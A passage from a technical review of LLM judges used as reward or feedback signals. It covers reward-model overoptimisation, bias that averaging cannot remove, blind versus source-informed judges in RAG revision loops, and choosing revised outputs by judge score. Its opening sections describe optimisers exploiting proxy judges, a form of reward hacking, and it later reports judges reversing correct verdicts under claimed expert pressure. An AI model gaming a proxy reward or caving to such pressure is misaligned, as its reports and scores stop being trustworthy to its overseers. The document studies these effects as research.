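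Stopping at the peak is harder than these formulas suggest, because the proxy score kept rising after the gold score started falling, so stopping in time requires some measurements from outside the judge. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard in RL, acted only like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Larger proxies and more training data helped more.

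In the noise model, independent, normally distributed noise can't lower the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the optimised answers no longer resembled those the proxy had learned from. These results cover only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, and any gap between the gold model and people is additional.

### What later work confirmed and revised

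*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The RL curve fit these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline, so the optimiser may still exploit other biases after a team blocks a known one.

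Gao and colleagues also predicted that retraining the judge on fresh labels would help. They expected that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. Overoptimisation shrank, especially when they trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Their models were small, and they again used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

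The 2022 paper gave no clear rule for how much the amount of training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. The safe distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence, should grow only with log M. Their theory models optimisation as choosing among normally distributed draws using noisy evidence, much like the first model above. It fitted their experiments well, but for the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

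The evidence closest to a RAG loop comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained story-writing models on the preferences of LLM judges that write out their verdicts, then rated the results with a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with this evaluator more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The rating of a writer trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

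Again, a judge's accuracy on finished texts was a poor guide to its usefulness in a loop, but the ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain. The evaluator gave verdicts without reasoning, as did the judges that ranked higher, so it may share their errors. A follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

### Why more verdicts don't remove a bias

Averaging several verdicts from an LLM judge reduces random noise but not bias. If each verdict has the same bias B and independent noise with standard deviation s, the typical error of an average of K verdicts is √(B² + s²/K). With B = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the error falls from 0.36 for one verdict to 0.22 for nine, and it cannot fall below 0.2 however many verdicts are averaged.

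Averaging verdicts can even speed up the drift in a loop. The feature in the earlier example adds 0.2 to the score but lowers quality by 0.1. With one verdict on each version, the version with an extra unit of the feature outscores the other 68% of the time, and with nine verdicts on each, this rises to 92%. Averaging also makes real improvements easier to detect, so it is most useful early on, while there are still large ones to find.

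Repeated verdicts also share more of their error than the formula assumes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges vote several times on deliberately difficult pairs of answers. Errors in repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Under the standard formula for the effective number of votes, K/(1 + (K − 1)r), where K is the number of votes and r is their average correlation, five such votes are worth barely more than one. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

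Panels of different models do better, but by less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones and didn't meaningfully outperform the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

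## Revising answers on reports from a judge that has not seen the sources

A user asked a RAG assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The exchange comes from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with errors marked by human annotators, who marked this answer as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the answer alone in three runs, and it found nothing wrong each time. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the answer, because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly up to $400 or $500.

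More votes from this judge would not have helped, because nothing in the answer shows whether the system's passages contained information on cost. The answer is fluent and cautious, and a good system should decline to guess when its passages lack that information. If the judge misses an error of this kind in a revision loop, the answer stays as it was. False complaints do more damage because the system acts on them.

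### Why a stronger judge did not close the gap

Kumar and colleagues tested how withholding the source affects LLM judges, using 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges labelled every claim twice, once from the claim alone and once with the document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not much better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its score without the document was only 0.012 higher.

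The same three judges also looked for the marked errors in RAGTruth answers. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flagged text that was really wrong:

| Judge | Answer only | Answer and passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

On this test, a better judge was worth paying for only once it could see the passages.

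"The cost cannot be determined" is correct if the passages don't mention cost and wrong if they give a range, but a judge that reads only the answer can't tell which is the case because it receives the same text in both. A stronger judge has more general knowledge, which helps with claims about well-known facts, but general knowledge of building costs doesn't reveal what three particular passages contain. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly argues that judges in general rely on their prior beliefs when they lack the decisive evidence, and may penalise valid answers that they don't recognise. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nearly equal blind scores from three judges don't prove that no judge could do better.

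Checking an answer for internal contradictions cannot replace checking it against the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to the blind judge, it raised fewer false alarms, but the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. Those errors contradicted the passages, not other parts of the answer.

### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge doesn't need the whole source to find most errors. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 RAGTruth answers, giving it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge had only the other 89% of the source, it raised nearly three times as many false alarms as it did with the full source.

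Supplying the wrong passages is riskier than supplying too many. With no source, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. Passages that belonged to a different question increased that to 20.9, while the correct passages reduced it to 7.5. Mixing the correct source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall (the share of marked errors found) by only five percentage points. The easiest improvement was to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for each complaint, which cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and barely affected recall.

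A known correct answer can replace the source for some tasks but not for others. On HaluEval QA, a set of questions with one correct answer each, a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the source material. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article lowered the judge's score from 0.769 to 0.618, because it flagged many more accurate sentences. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out, and the judge probably treated those facts as unsupported. Good cited reports can differ in the same way, so a RAG team with only one reference report should be wary of using it as the judge's evidence.

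The results on RAGTruth passages and news summaries are less reliable than those on LLM-AggreFact. Kumar and colleagues scored them by having a small language model decide whether each complaint pointed to a marked error. In one large comparison, showing the judge the source raised recall by 26 points under this method but lowered it by 3 points under a stricter method based on quoted text.

### The repair loop

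To find out what happens when a system acts on such reports, Kumar and colleagues built a loop with four steps:

1. A language model answers a request.
2. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the defects it finds.
3. The model that wrote the answer revises it using the list. If the judge reports no defects, the answer stays as it is.
4. An automatic check scores the revised answer.

No LLM judge takes part in the scoring, so the system can't raise its score by satisfying one. Kumar and colleagues compared revisions based on reports from the blind judge and the informed judge with revisions made under two other conditions. In one, the model received an exact list of the defects the check had found. In the other, it received only an instruction to revise.

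They ran the loop on three datasets. IFEval contains instructions with constraints that a program can verify, such as length, format or required keywords. HaluEval QA tests factual questions, and GSM8K is the set of school arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote and revised the answers on all three, and Qwen3 14B also did so on IFEval. These are the scores after one round:

| Report to the model | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval QA, answers correct | GSM8K, solutions correct |
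|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact defect list | 90% | 81% | 91% |

### What the blind judge's reports broke

The largest loss from the blind judge's reports was on IFEval, where the models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 constraints in total. After the reports, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. With no report, they fixed 98 and broke 56, so they broke about six times as many constraints with the reports and fixed no more.

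On IFEval, the blind judge saw the response but not the instruction. If a user had asked for a reply entirely in lower case, the judge could easily have complained about missing capitals, and a model that obeyed would have broken the constraint. Kumar and colleagues found that, of the 331 constraints the models broke when revising, the judge had wrongly flagged 185. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while making other edits.

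The fix-and-break formula from the previous section shows where these rates would lead if they stayed constant. Kumar and colleagues do not make this calculation. It assumes that 1,398 of the 1,664 constraints (84%) were met at the start and 266 failed, and it uses the published net changes to work out the number of fixes in the last two rows.

| Report to the model | Fixed | Broken | Share of failures fixed (f) | Share of passes broken (k) | Limit, f/(f + k) |
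|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 90 | 331 | 34% | 24% | 0.59 |
| None, only "revise" | 98 | 56 | 37% | 4% | 0.90 |
| Informed judge | about 127 | 64 | 48% | 5% | 0.91 |
| Exact defect list | about 111 | 13 | 42% | 1% | 0.98 |

Kumar and colleagues also ran the loop for three rounds on 300 of the responses, with new reports each time. Under the blind judge, the share of constraints met fell from 0.851 to 0.731, then 0.706, then 0.683. With constant rates, the formula predicts a faster fall from the same start, to 0.70, 0.64 and 0.61.

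The first round did somewhat less damage on these 300 responses than on the full set, but that explains only part of the gap. Even from the measured 0.731, constant rates would have lowered the share to 0.65 in the second round, whereas it fell only to 0.706, probably partly because the constraints that were easiest to break broke first. The formula also overestimated the result for the exact defect list, which levelled off at 0.931 rather than 0.98, probably because the easiest failures were fixed first. The blind judge's limit of 0.59 is therefore a poor forecast. But the share fell almost as much in the third round (0.023) as in the second (0.025), so the measurements don't show where the decline would have stopped.

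Few deployed judges are given as little information as this one, but many lack the system prompt, where developers often put rules about format, length or citation. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by removing such requirements from the requests they gave the judge. The models then fixed 28 constraints and broke 66 on the 300-response subset. The share of constraints met fell by 8.0 points, to 13.9 points below the result with no report. Two repeat runs gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points. This was an exploratory test on one dataset, but it suggests that hiding only some of the requirements can do nearly as much harm as hiding the whole task.

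### The condition closest to deployed RAG

HaluEval QA is a better guide to a RAG system whose judge never receives the retrieved passages, because its blind judge saw both the question and the answer and lacked only the source material. After revision with the judge's reports, the share of correct answers fell by 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 7.0). After revision with no report, it fell by 3.0 points (interval from a loss of 6.3 to a gain of 0.3). With only 300 questions, Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the blind judge's reports did any harm beyond that of asking for a revision.

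In another of their experiments, a blind judge flagged 54% of correct answers on HaluEval QA when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. With the source material, the judge flagged 15%. When it saw the question, the judge seems to have formed its own view of the correct answer and flagged answers that differed. This explanation is uncertain because the prompts for the two blind conditions also differed in wording. Such a judge would be particularly troublesome for questions about a company's internal documents, where the correct answer may well differ from what a model learned in training.

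The loss was larger when Kumar and colleagues replaced Gemini with a blind Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of correct answers fell by 7.3 points, and by 6.3 and 6.7 points in two repeat runs. That is about twice the 3.0-point loss from revising without a report, although the paper gives no interval for the difference. For RAG, there is therefore good evidence that revising on a blind judge's reports can lower accuracy, but weaker evidence that the reports lower it more than a bare request to revise.

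### Harm from being asked to revise

On GSM8K, the bare request did by far the most damage. Llama turned 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 19.3 points, compared with 3.7 points under the blind judge. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check an IFEval constraint by rereading the instruction, but has nothing further to consult once it has solved an arithmetic problem. The blind judge probably did less harm partly because it didn't always ask for changes. When it found no defects, the solution was left alone, whereas Llama had to revise every solution when it had no report.

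Zhang found a 25.5-point gain for the same model on the same kind of problem. The results differ mainly because Llama started with 88% of its solutions correct here and only 17% in Zhang's test. It fixed and broke solutions at similar rates in both. From the counts that Kumar and colleagues give, it fixed about 31% of its wrong solutions and broke 26% of its correct ones, compared with 35% and 19% in Zhang's test.

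The more accurate a system already is, the more reliable its revisions must be to avoid lowering its score. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that a system that is right 95% of the time must fix its errors at 19 times the rate at which it breaks correct answers just to stay level. At 75%, three times is enough. He applies this to an experiment in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), where GPT-4 began with 191 of 200 arithmetic problems correct. After it reviewed its own answers, 183 were correct. When the experimenters used the true answers to restrict revision to the nine wrong solutions, GPT-4 fixed four of them, which raised the total to 195.

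The wording of the revision request also affects how much accuracy falls. Zhang tested five revision instructions with eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, starting from the same initial answers each time. All five lowered accuracy on average, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful requests to change the answer added more new errors than corrections. A judge's list of defects is also a forceful request, since it implies that something must change.

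Repeating the process doesn't solve the problem if the model can't recognise when an answer is already right. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models checking their own work did not reliably identify correct responses, and made them wrong after several rounds of correction.

### Accurate complaints matter more than many complaints

On IFEval, the model fixed a similar number of constraints with every kind of report, from 90 to 128. The number it broke ranged from 13 with the exact defect list to 331 with the blind judge. Helpful and harmful reports therefore differed mostly in how many constraints they caused the model to break.

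Passing on fewer complaints helps only up to a point. When Kumar and colleagues sent the model only the blind judge's most severe complaint, its loss on the 300-response subset shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. A score alone, from 1 to 5, can indicate that something is wrong but not what to change. Even when the score came from an informed judge, the model gained only 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 with no report.

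A judge that sees the source can still make inaccurate complaints. On GSM8K, the informed Gemini judge saw the problem, but only about 20% of its complaints were correct, and the models broke 29 solutions while fixing 23. On IFEval, its reports were not clearly better than no report. Revising with them gained 1.3 points more than revising without a report on the full set, but 1.1 points less on the 300-response subset. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. On every dataset, every judge reversed some of its correct verdicts when given a note claiming that an expert had already found unmet requirements, or had found that everything was met.

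The second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was much more useful once it was informed. With the relevant material, it raised scores by 7.1 points on IFEval, 15.7 on HaluEval QA and 5.7 on GSM8K. Without that material, it lowered scores on all three. Repeat runs moved scores in the same directions, so in these tests blind reports did harm whichever judge wrote them, but the benefit of informed reports depended on the judge. Haiku's single-answer comparisons on LLM-AggreFact showed little sign of this difference, since all three informed judges scored within 0.02 of one another.

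A report's usefulness depends on its detail as well as its accuracy. On HaluEval QA and GSM8K, informed Haiku's reports led to larger gains than the exact defect list did, because that list stated only that the answer was wrong. A model that knows its answer is wrong may still not know how to correct it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models answered multiple-choice questions and then learned whether each answer was right, but not what the right answer was. They scored only 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they reflected unaided.

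The evidence that accurate reports matter most is only suggestive. Kumar and colleagues first predicted a different ordering of the reports on IFEval, and were wrong. They then noticed the pattern in the reports' accuracy and tested it on the other two datasets, where it held. But each of those tests ranked only three kinds of report, so the predicted order had a one-in-six chance of appearing by luck. The exact defect list was also bound to be the most accurate.

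The whole paper deserves similar caution. It is a preprint from a company, Hosho, and its predictions were recorded in a private repository with no outside timestamp. Of the 81 predictions tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance, and most of the quantitative predictions drawn from the paper's theory failed. The paper reports these failures in full, and its main predictions about the blind judge on IFEval succeeded. Revising on that judge's reports broke at least as many constraints as it fixed, the score fell in every round, and it ended no higher than in the no-report condition. A program, rather than another model, checked whether the constraints were met. These results are still weaker evidence about RAG than they first appear, because the judge had not seen the task itself and the revising models were small.

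### Revising with the evidence in view

Independent question-answering experiments show that revision can improve answers considerably when the reviser has relevant passages. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,870 questions from memory, then revised each answer using five retrieved passages. No judge criticised the drafts. Across three retrieval methods, revision corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of all drafts and turned 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 47.4% to between 53.7% and 57.8%.

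By those figures, the weakest of the three methods fixed about 18% of wrong drafts and broke 6% of correct ones. If those rates stayed constant over repeated revisions, accuracy would level off at about 73%, well above where the drafts started. A RAG system would probably gain less, because its first answer already draws on retrieved passages, while these drafts were written from memory. The estimate also depends on a model that graded the answers against accepted ones. An independent annotator checked 480 pairs of drafts and revisions and found a smaller net gain of 2.8 points, with an interval that included zero. That sample happened to contain a higher share of harmful revisions than the full set, by both the annotator's grades and the model's.

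Retrieved passages can also mislead the reviser. When none of them contained an accepted answer, revision made 16.5% of correct drafts wrong with that same method, and 21.1% with the method that corrected the most drafts overall. Even a passage that contains the right answer can mislead. Llama had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, and the top passage supported that answer, but it also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and Llama changed its answer to her. The revision prompt instructed Llama to keep its draft unless the evidence clearly supported another answer. Using a neutral prompt instead lowered accuracy by a further 0.3 to 0.9 points.

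Models also commonly make the opposite error of keeping a wrong answer despite good evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation, then supplied passages containing the right one. When the earlier answer was stated confidently, the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, fell by 16.1 points. When a user insisted that the wrong answer was right, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. A confident but mistaken report from a judge might have a similar effect, although Pagadala and colleagues didn't test one.

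They also found that the way evidence reaches the reviser matters. In a separate test with search agents, putting the right page at the top of the search results often failed because the agent never opened it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the agent's input raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with putting in an uninformative passage. A revision loop may therefore benefit much less from the passages if the judge sees them but the reviser gets only a list of complaints.

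Some systems limit the damage by making revision harder to trigger. Revision can work well when the trigger is reliable. In *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026), retries guided by the correct answers raised accuracy on 150 financial questions from 53% to 86%. A deployed system doesn't have the correct answers, and the paper notes that without them, the system can retry an answer that was already correct and introduce new errors.

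*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) guards against bad revisions without using the correct answer. The system searches for evidence about its draft answer, then has a model choose whether to keep or revise it. Any revision must pass a fixed set of program checks before it replaces the draft. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system changed only 5.6% of its outputs in the run the paper describes in detail, improving 180 results and worsening 8.

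## Choosing among revised outputs by judge score

A revision loop can keep every version it produces and return the one with the highest judge score. A bad revision then does no harm if the judge scores it below a better version. To measure how often judges do this, researchers need to know the true quality of every version. For prose answers, that would require people to grade thousands of nearly identical drafts.

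Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, avoided this by using a task outside RAG. A language model converts a picture of a table into HTML, and a program compares each version with the correct table. The loop doesn't use the program's results, so they can serve as an independent check on every choice the judge makes.

### A loop with a fixed measure

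The program calculates TEDS, or tree-edit-distance-based similarity. It treats an HTML table as a tree whose leaves are the cells, and finds d, the total weight of the edits needed to turn the system's tree into the correct one. TEDS is 1 − d / n, where n is the number of nodes in the larger tree, so a perfect match scores 1.

A high TEDS doesn't guarantee a useful table. Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, had three people rate 518 extracted tables, and TEDS had a correlation of only 0.68 with their average ratings. A lost decimal point barely lowers TEDS, while a harmless change of layout can lower it a lot. An LLM judge that saw the correct table had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings, but the raters also saw an LLM's list of possible differences, which may have favoured the judge. Kim's judges never saw the correct table, because a system that already had it wouldn't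 need to extract it.

In Kim's loop, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both wrote and judged the tables. It wrote the first version from the picture alone. In each of seven further rounds, the judge received the picture and the latest version and returned a score from 0 to 100 with a list of up to five errors. The generator then rewrote the table using the picture, the latest version and that list. Neither role had anything else from earlier rounds. Kim ran the loop on 476 tables from FinTabNet, which is drawn from company annual reports, and 272 from OmniDocBench, which includes academic papers, textbooks and newspapers.

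Kim then compared ways of choosing among the eight versions. Besides using the original judge's scores, Kim had Gemini score the FinTabNet versions again with a stricter prompt, and had GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 score smaller samples of them. The baselines were choosing the first version, the last version or a random one. The upper bound was choosing the version with the highest TEDS, which a deployed system could not identify.

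### Better versions that the judge did not find

On FinTabNet, average TEDS fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. On OmniDocBench, the average was flat because gains in 21% of tables offset losses in 26%. TEDS fell by more than 0.10, Kim's threshold for a severe loss, in 11.8% of FinTabNet tables and 4.4% of OmniDocBench tables. Some of the damaged tables still had perfect judge scores.

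The best of the loop's eight versions was on average 0.019 better than the first on FinTabNet and 0.026 better on OmniDocBench. The table shows how much of this possible gain each rule recovered with the original judge. A negative figure means the chosen versions were on average worse than the first.

| Version returned | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% |
| Highest score, earliest if tied | −33% | 28% |
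| Highest score, random if tied | −74% | 22% |
| Highest score, latest if tied | −96% | 20% |
| Random | −77% | 10% |
| Last | −108% | 8% |
| Best by TEDS | 100% | 100% |

On FinTabNet, ignoring the judge and returning the first version worked better than any rule that used the judge's scores. Choosing the earliest of the tied versions beat random choice on both datasets. But quality on FinTabNet tended to fall from round to round, so favouring early versions would help there even if the scores were uninformative. Kim found that the earliest-version rule's result on FinTabNet was statistically indistinguishable from what uninformative scores would give.

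### Ties and rankings that change

The tie rule mattered so much because the judge often gave different versions of an output the same score. It tied 49.1% of such pairs on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even when two versions differed by at least 0.05 in TEDS, it tied them 42% and 24% of the time, respectively. About four-fifths of its scores were 95 or higher, which left little room to give an improved version a higher score.

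A judge can give finer scores and produce fewer ties without getting better at choosing. GPT-5.4 nano tied on only 6.4% of the FinTabNet pairs, but its ranking of the versions of a table had a slightly negative correlation with TEDS. None of the five judge set-ups had a correlation with TEDS above 0.13.

The rankings also changed when the original judge scored the same versions again. Kim repeated the scoring three times for 39 tables, and 69% of the versions got the same score each time. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, averaged 0.36. Three unrelated rankings would average about 0.33, although the many ties make that comparison rough. For 59% of the tables, the set of top-scoring versions differed between runs. Such inconsistency largely averages out in a ranking of whole systems, but it can change which version a loop returns.

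Kim also had the judge compare versions directly in a knockout tournament, with each pair shown in both orders. The judge agreed with TEDS on 48% of comparisons between different versions on FinTabNet and 49% on OmniDocBench, which is about chance. The tournament's winners were worse than versions chosen at random on FinTabNet and slightly better on OmniDocBench.

A more cautious rule is to replace the current version only when a new one beats its score by a set margin. With a margin of 20 points, this rule recovered 44.5% of the attainable gain on OmniDocBench, the best result of any rule there. But Kim picked that margin after seeing the results, and on FinTabNet it changed only 12 of the 476 tables and brought no improvement. Margins of 60 points or more rejected every revision on FinTabNet, so the rule always returned the first version. Stopping as soon as the judge reported no errors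 lowered quality on FinTabNet by 0.016.

### The same decline without the judge's complaints

To find the cause of the decline, Kim ran the loop again without the judge's complaints. The generator received only the picture, its previous version of the table and a general request to improve it. On the 99 FinTabNet tables that completed both runs, average TEDS fell by 0.0122 both with and without the complaints. Asking the model to rewrite a mostly correct table was therefore enough to cause the decline, much as a bare request to revise was enough to spoil correct arithmetic in the previous section.

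The complaints still affected individual tables. The generator changed its output in 46% of rounds with the complaints and 16% without them. A table's final TEDS differed between the two runs by 0.04 on average, but these differences cancelled out across tables.

An audit of 48 complaints suggests why. Twelve pointed to real errors, while 28 asked for something that conflicted with the correct table. When the generator acted on a complaint about a real error, TEDS rose in 11 of 12 cases. When it acted on a conflicting complaint, TEDS fell in 13 of 16. An LLM helped assign these labels. When Kim relabelled the complaints without seeing the original labels, the second result weakened from 13 of 16 to 13 of 20.

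Most of the conflicts were about conventions. In one example, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell of the first column, as in the correct table. The judge objected that this obscured the hierarchy, so the generator turned the label into a merged header across the whole table. FinTabNet doesn't use that layout, though many web developers might prefer it. Part of the measured loss is therefore a disagreement about format. Kim did not ask people which version they found more usable.

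Kim then tested an instruction to preserve the table's structure by treating the previous HTML as the default answer and changing it only where the picture gave clear evidence of a mistake. The generator started from the same first versions, without any complaints from the judge. Severe losses fell from 17 to 4 of the 476 FinTabNet tables, and from 6 to 2 of 272 on OmniDocBench, though the OmniDocBench drop could be chance.

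The instruction made the loop safer, but Kim found no evidence that it improved the tables on average. It may also fail when the judge's complaints are present. In a smaller exploratory test on FinTabNet, the instruction cut the rate of severe losses from 8.1% to 1.0% when there were no complaints. When there were complaints, the rate was 12.1% with the instruction and 11.1% without it. The generator may treat a specific complaint as the clear evidence that the instruction requires.

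The equal declines of 0.0122 are less certain than they look, because average TEDS barely changed in later runs without complaints or the instruction. The severe losses are stronger evidence that rewriting alone can do damage, because they also occurred in the full samples without complaints.

The result also depends on the model that writes the tables. Kim repeated the loop on 100 tables with five other generators. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 0.57 and gained 0.09, while Kimi K2.6 started at 0.86 and lost 0.06. For the generator with the most room to improve, the judge's choices beat random ones under every tie rule. This fits the fix-and-break model, but a team can't measure how much room a generator has to improve without correct answers.

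### Choosing among chat answers

Kim's judge might have failed because reading tables from pictures is unusually hard. Landesberg found a similar weakness in the chat experiment described earlier, where GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt. GPT-5's choices achieved 21.0% of the gain in average quality that always choosing the best answer would have achieved over choosing at random. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

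By the selection formula, the share of the gain a judge recovers should equal its correlation *within* prompts, which was 0.27 for GPT-5, and not its overall correlation of 0.47. Landesberg's results for five other judges, on 500 prompts, fit that prediction fairly well:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
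| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The best of these judges would be useful for selection, but the figures depend on how similar the candidates are. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to the candidates in the main test, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart. In a pilot on 24 prompts, where all four answers came from the same model, GPT-4.1 mini recovered only 2%. The pilot is closer to how a RAG system would generate candidates, but its sample is tiny.

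Ties were again part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a 500-prompt subset, at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores for each answer reduced that share to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly helped much more. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison, though some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures. The advantage disappeared when the judge had to choose among four answers by comparing every pair. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% this way, compared with 26.2% using separate scores, and GPT-5 recovered 68.6%, compared with 79.8%, in a pilot on 40 prompts. The 61.2% result therefore applies to choosing between two answers, and a system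 with more candidates would need its own test.

Landesberg's recovery figures are not directly comparable with those in Kim's table, because Landesberg counts a random choice as zero and Kim counts the first version as zero. On Landesberg's scale, Kim reports 24.5% for FinTabNet and 19.4% for OmniDocBench, compared with Landesberg's 21%. Kim's figures match the tie-breaking rule that favours early versions, whereas Landesberg broke ties at random. With random tie-breaking, Kim's averages give about 2% for FinTabNet and 13% for OmniDocBench.

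### From tables to answers with sources

Like Kim's tables, a RAG answer must be faithful to a source, and its successive versions may differ only in a few details, so ties, unstable rankings and needless rewriting can occur in RAG too. Losses as large as Kim's are less likely, because a report can state a fact in many acceptable ways, whereas TEDS penalises any departure from one layout. The closest equivalent in RAG is a fixed rule about citations or format, which a revision can break while making the answer look better.

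The closest test with retrieved text is in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026). A 7-billion-parameter judge received the passages for 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage, and chose among four short answers to each. Its choices were exactly right 15.67% of the time, compared with 15.33% for a majority vote among the candidates. On a separate set of 30 questions, the judge did 10 percentage points worse than the vote, a difference of only three questions.

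The researchers then let the judge overrule the majority only if its preferred answer appeared word for word in the passages and the majority's answer did not. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly derived answer that did. With the same judge and candidates, accuracy rose to 17.33%, a gain of five questions in 300. The models were small, and a word-for-word check would reject most good sentences in a longer report, but the experiment shows how a team can use a weak judge without letting it decide alone.

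*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on longer work by research agents that gather evidence. The judges were less accurate at finding the one sound result among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with a single alternative. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) used a judge to select among critical questions written about an argument. The judge's selection raised the share of useful questions by 3.4 points over random selection, while a perfect selection would have raised it by 34.2.

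The best evidence for selection comes from the open-ended questions in Zhang and colleagues' study of judges as training signals. When a judge chose among four answers, quality was 7.8 points higher than with a single answer, and with 40 answers the gain was 17.2 points. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen answers. One of the two judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, so shared preferences may account for part of the gain.

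These candidates were separate attempts at the same question, and their average quality stayed about the same however many the system generated. In Kim's FinTabNet loop, each version instead inherited the damage done to the one before. Separate attempts avoid that damage, but a judge may still be unable to choose well among them. When Kim generated eight separate versions of 40 tables, the judge's choices were statistically indistinguishable from random.

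### Judges that see earlier scores

Kim's judge scored each version without seeing its earlier scores. Many loops keep a history, and a judge that reads it may no longer assess the new version on its merits. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight judges and 20 fixed texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below the pass mark, so it held no information about the text.

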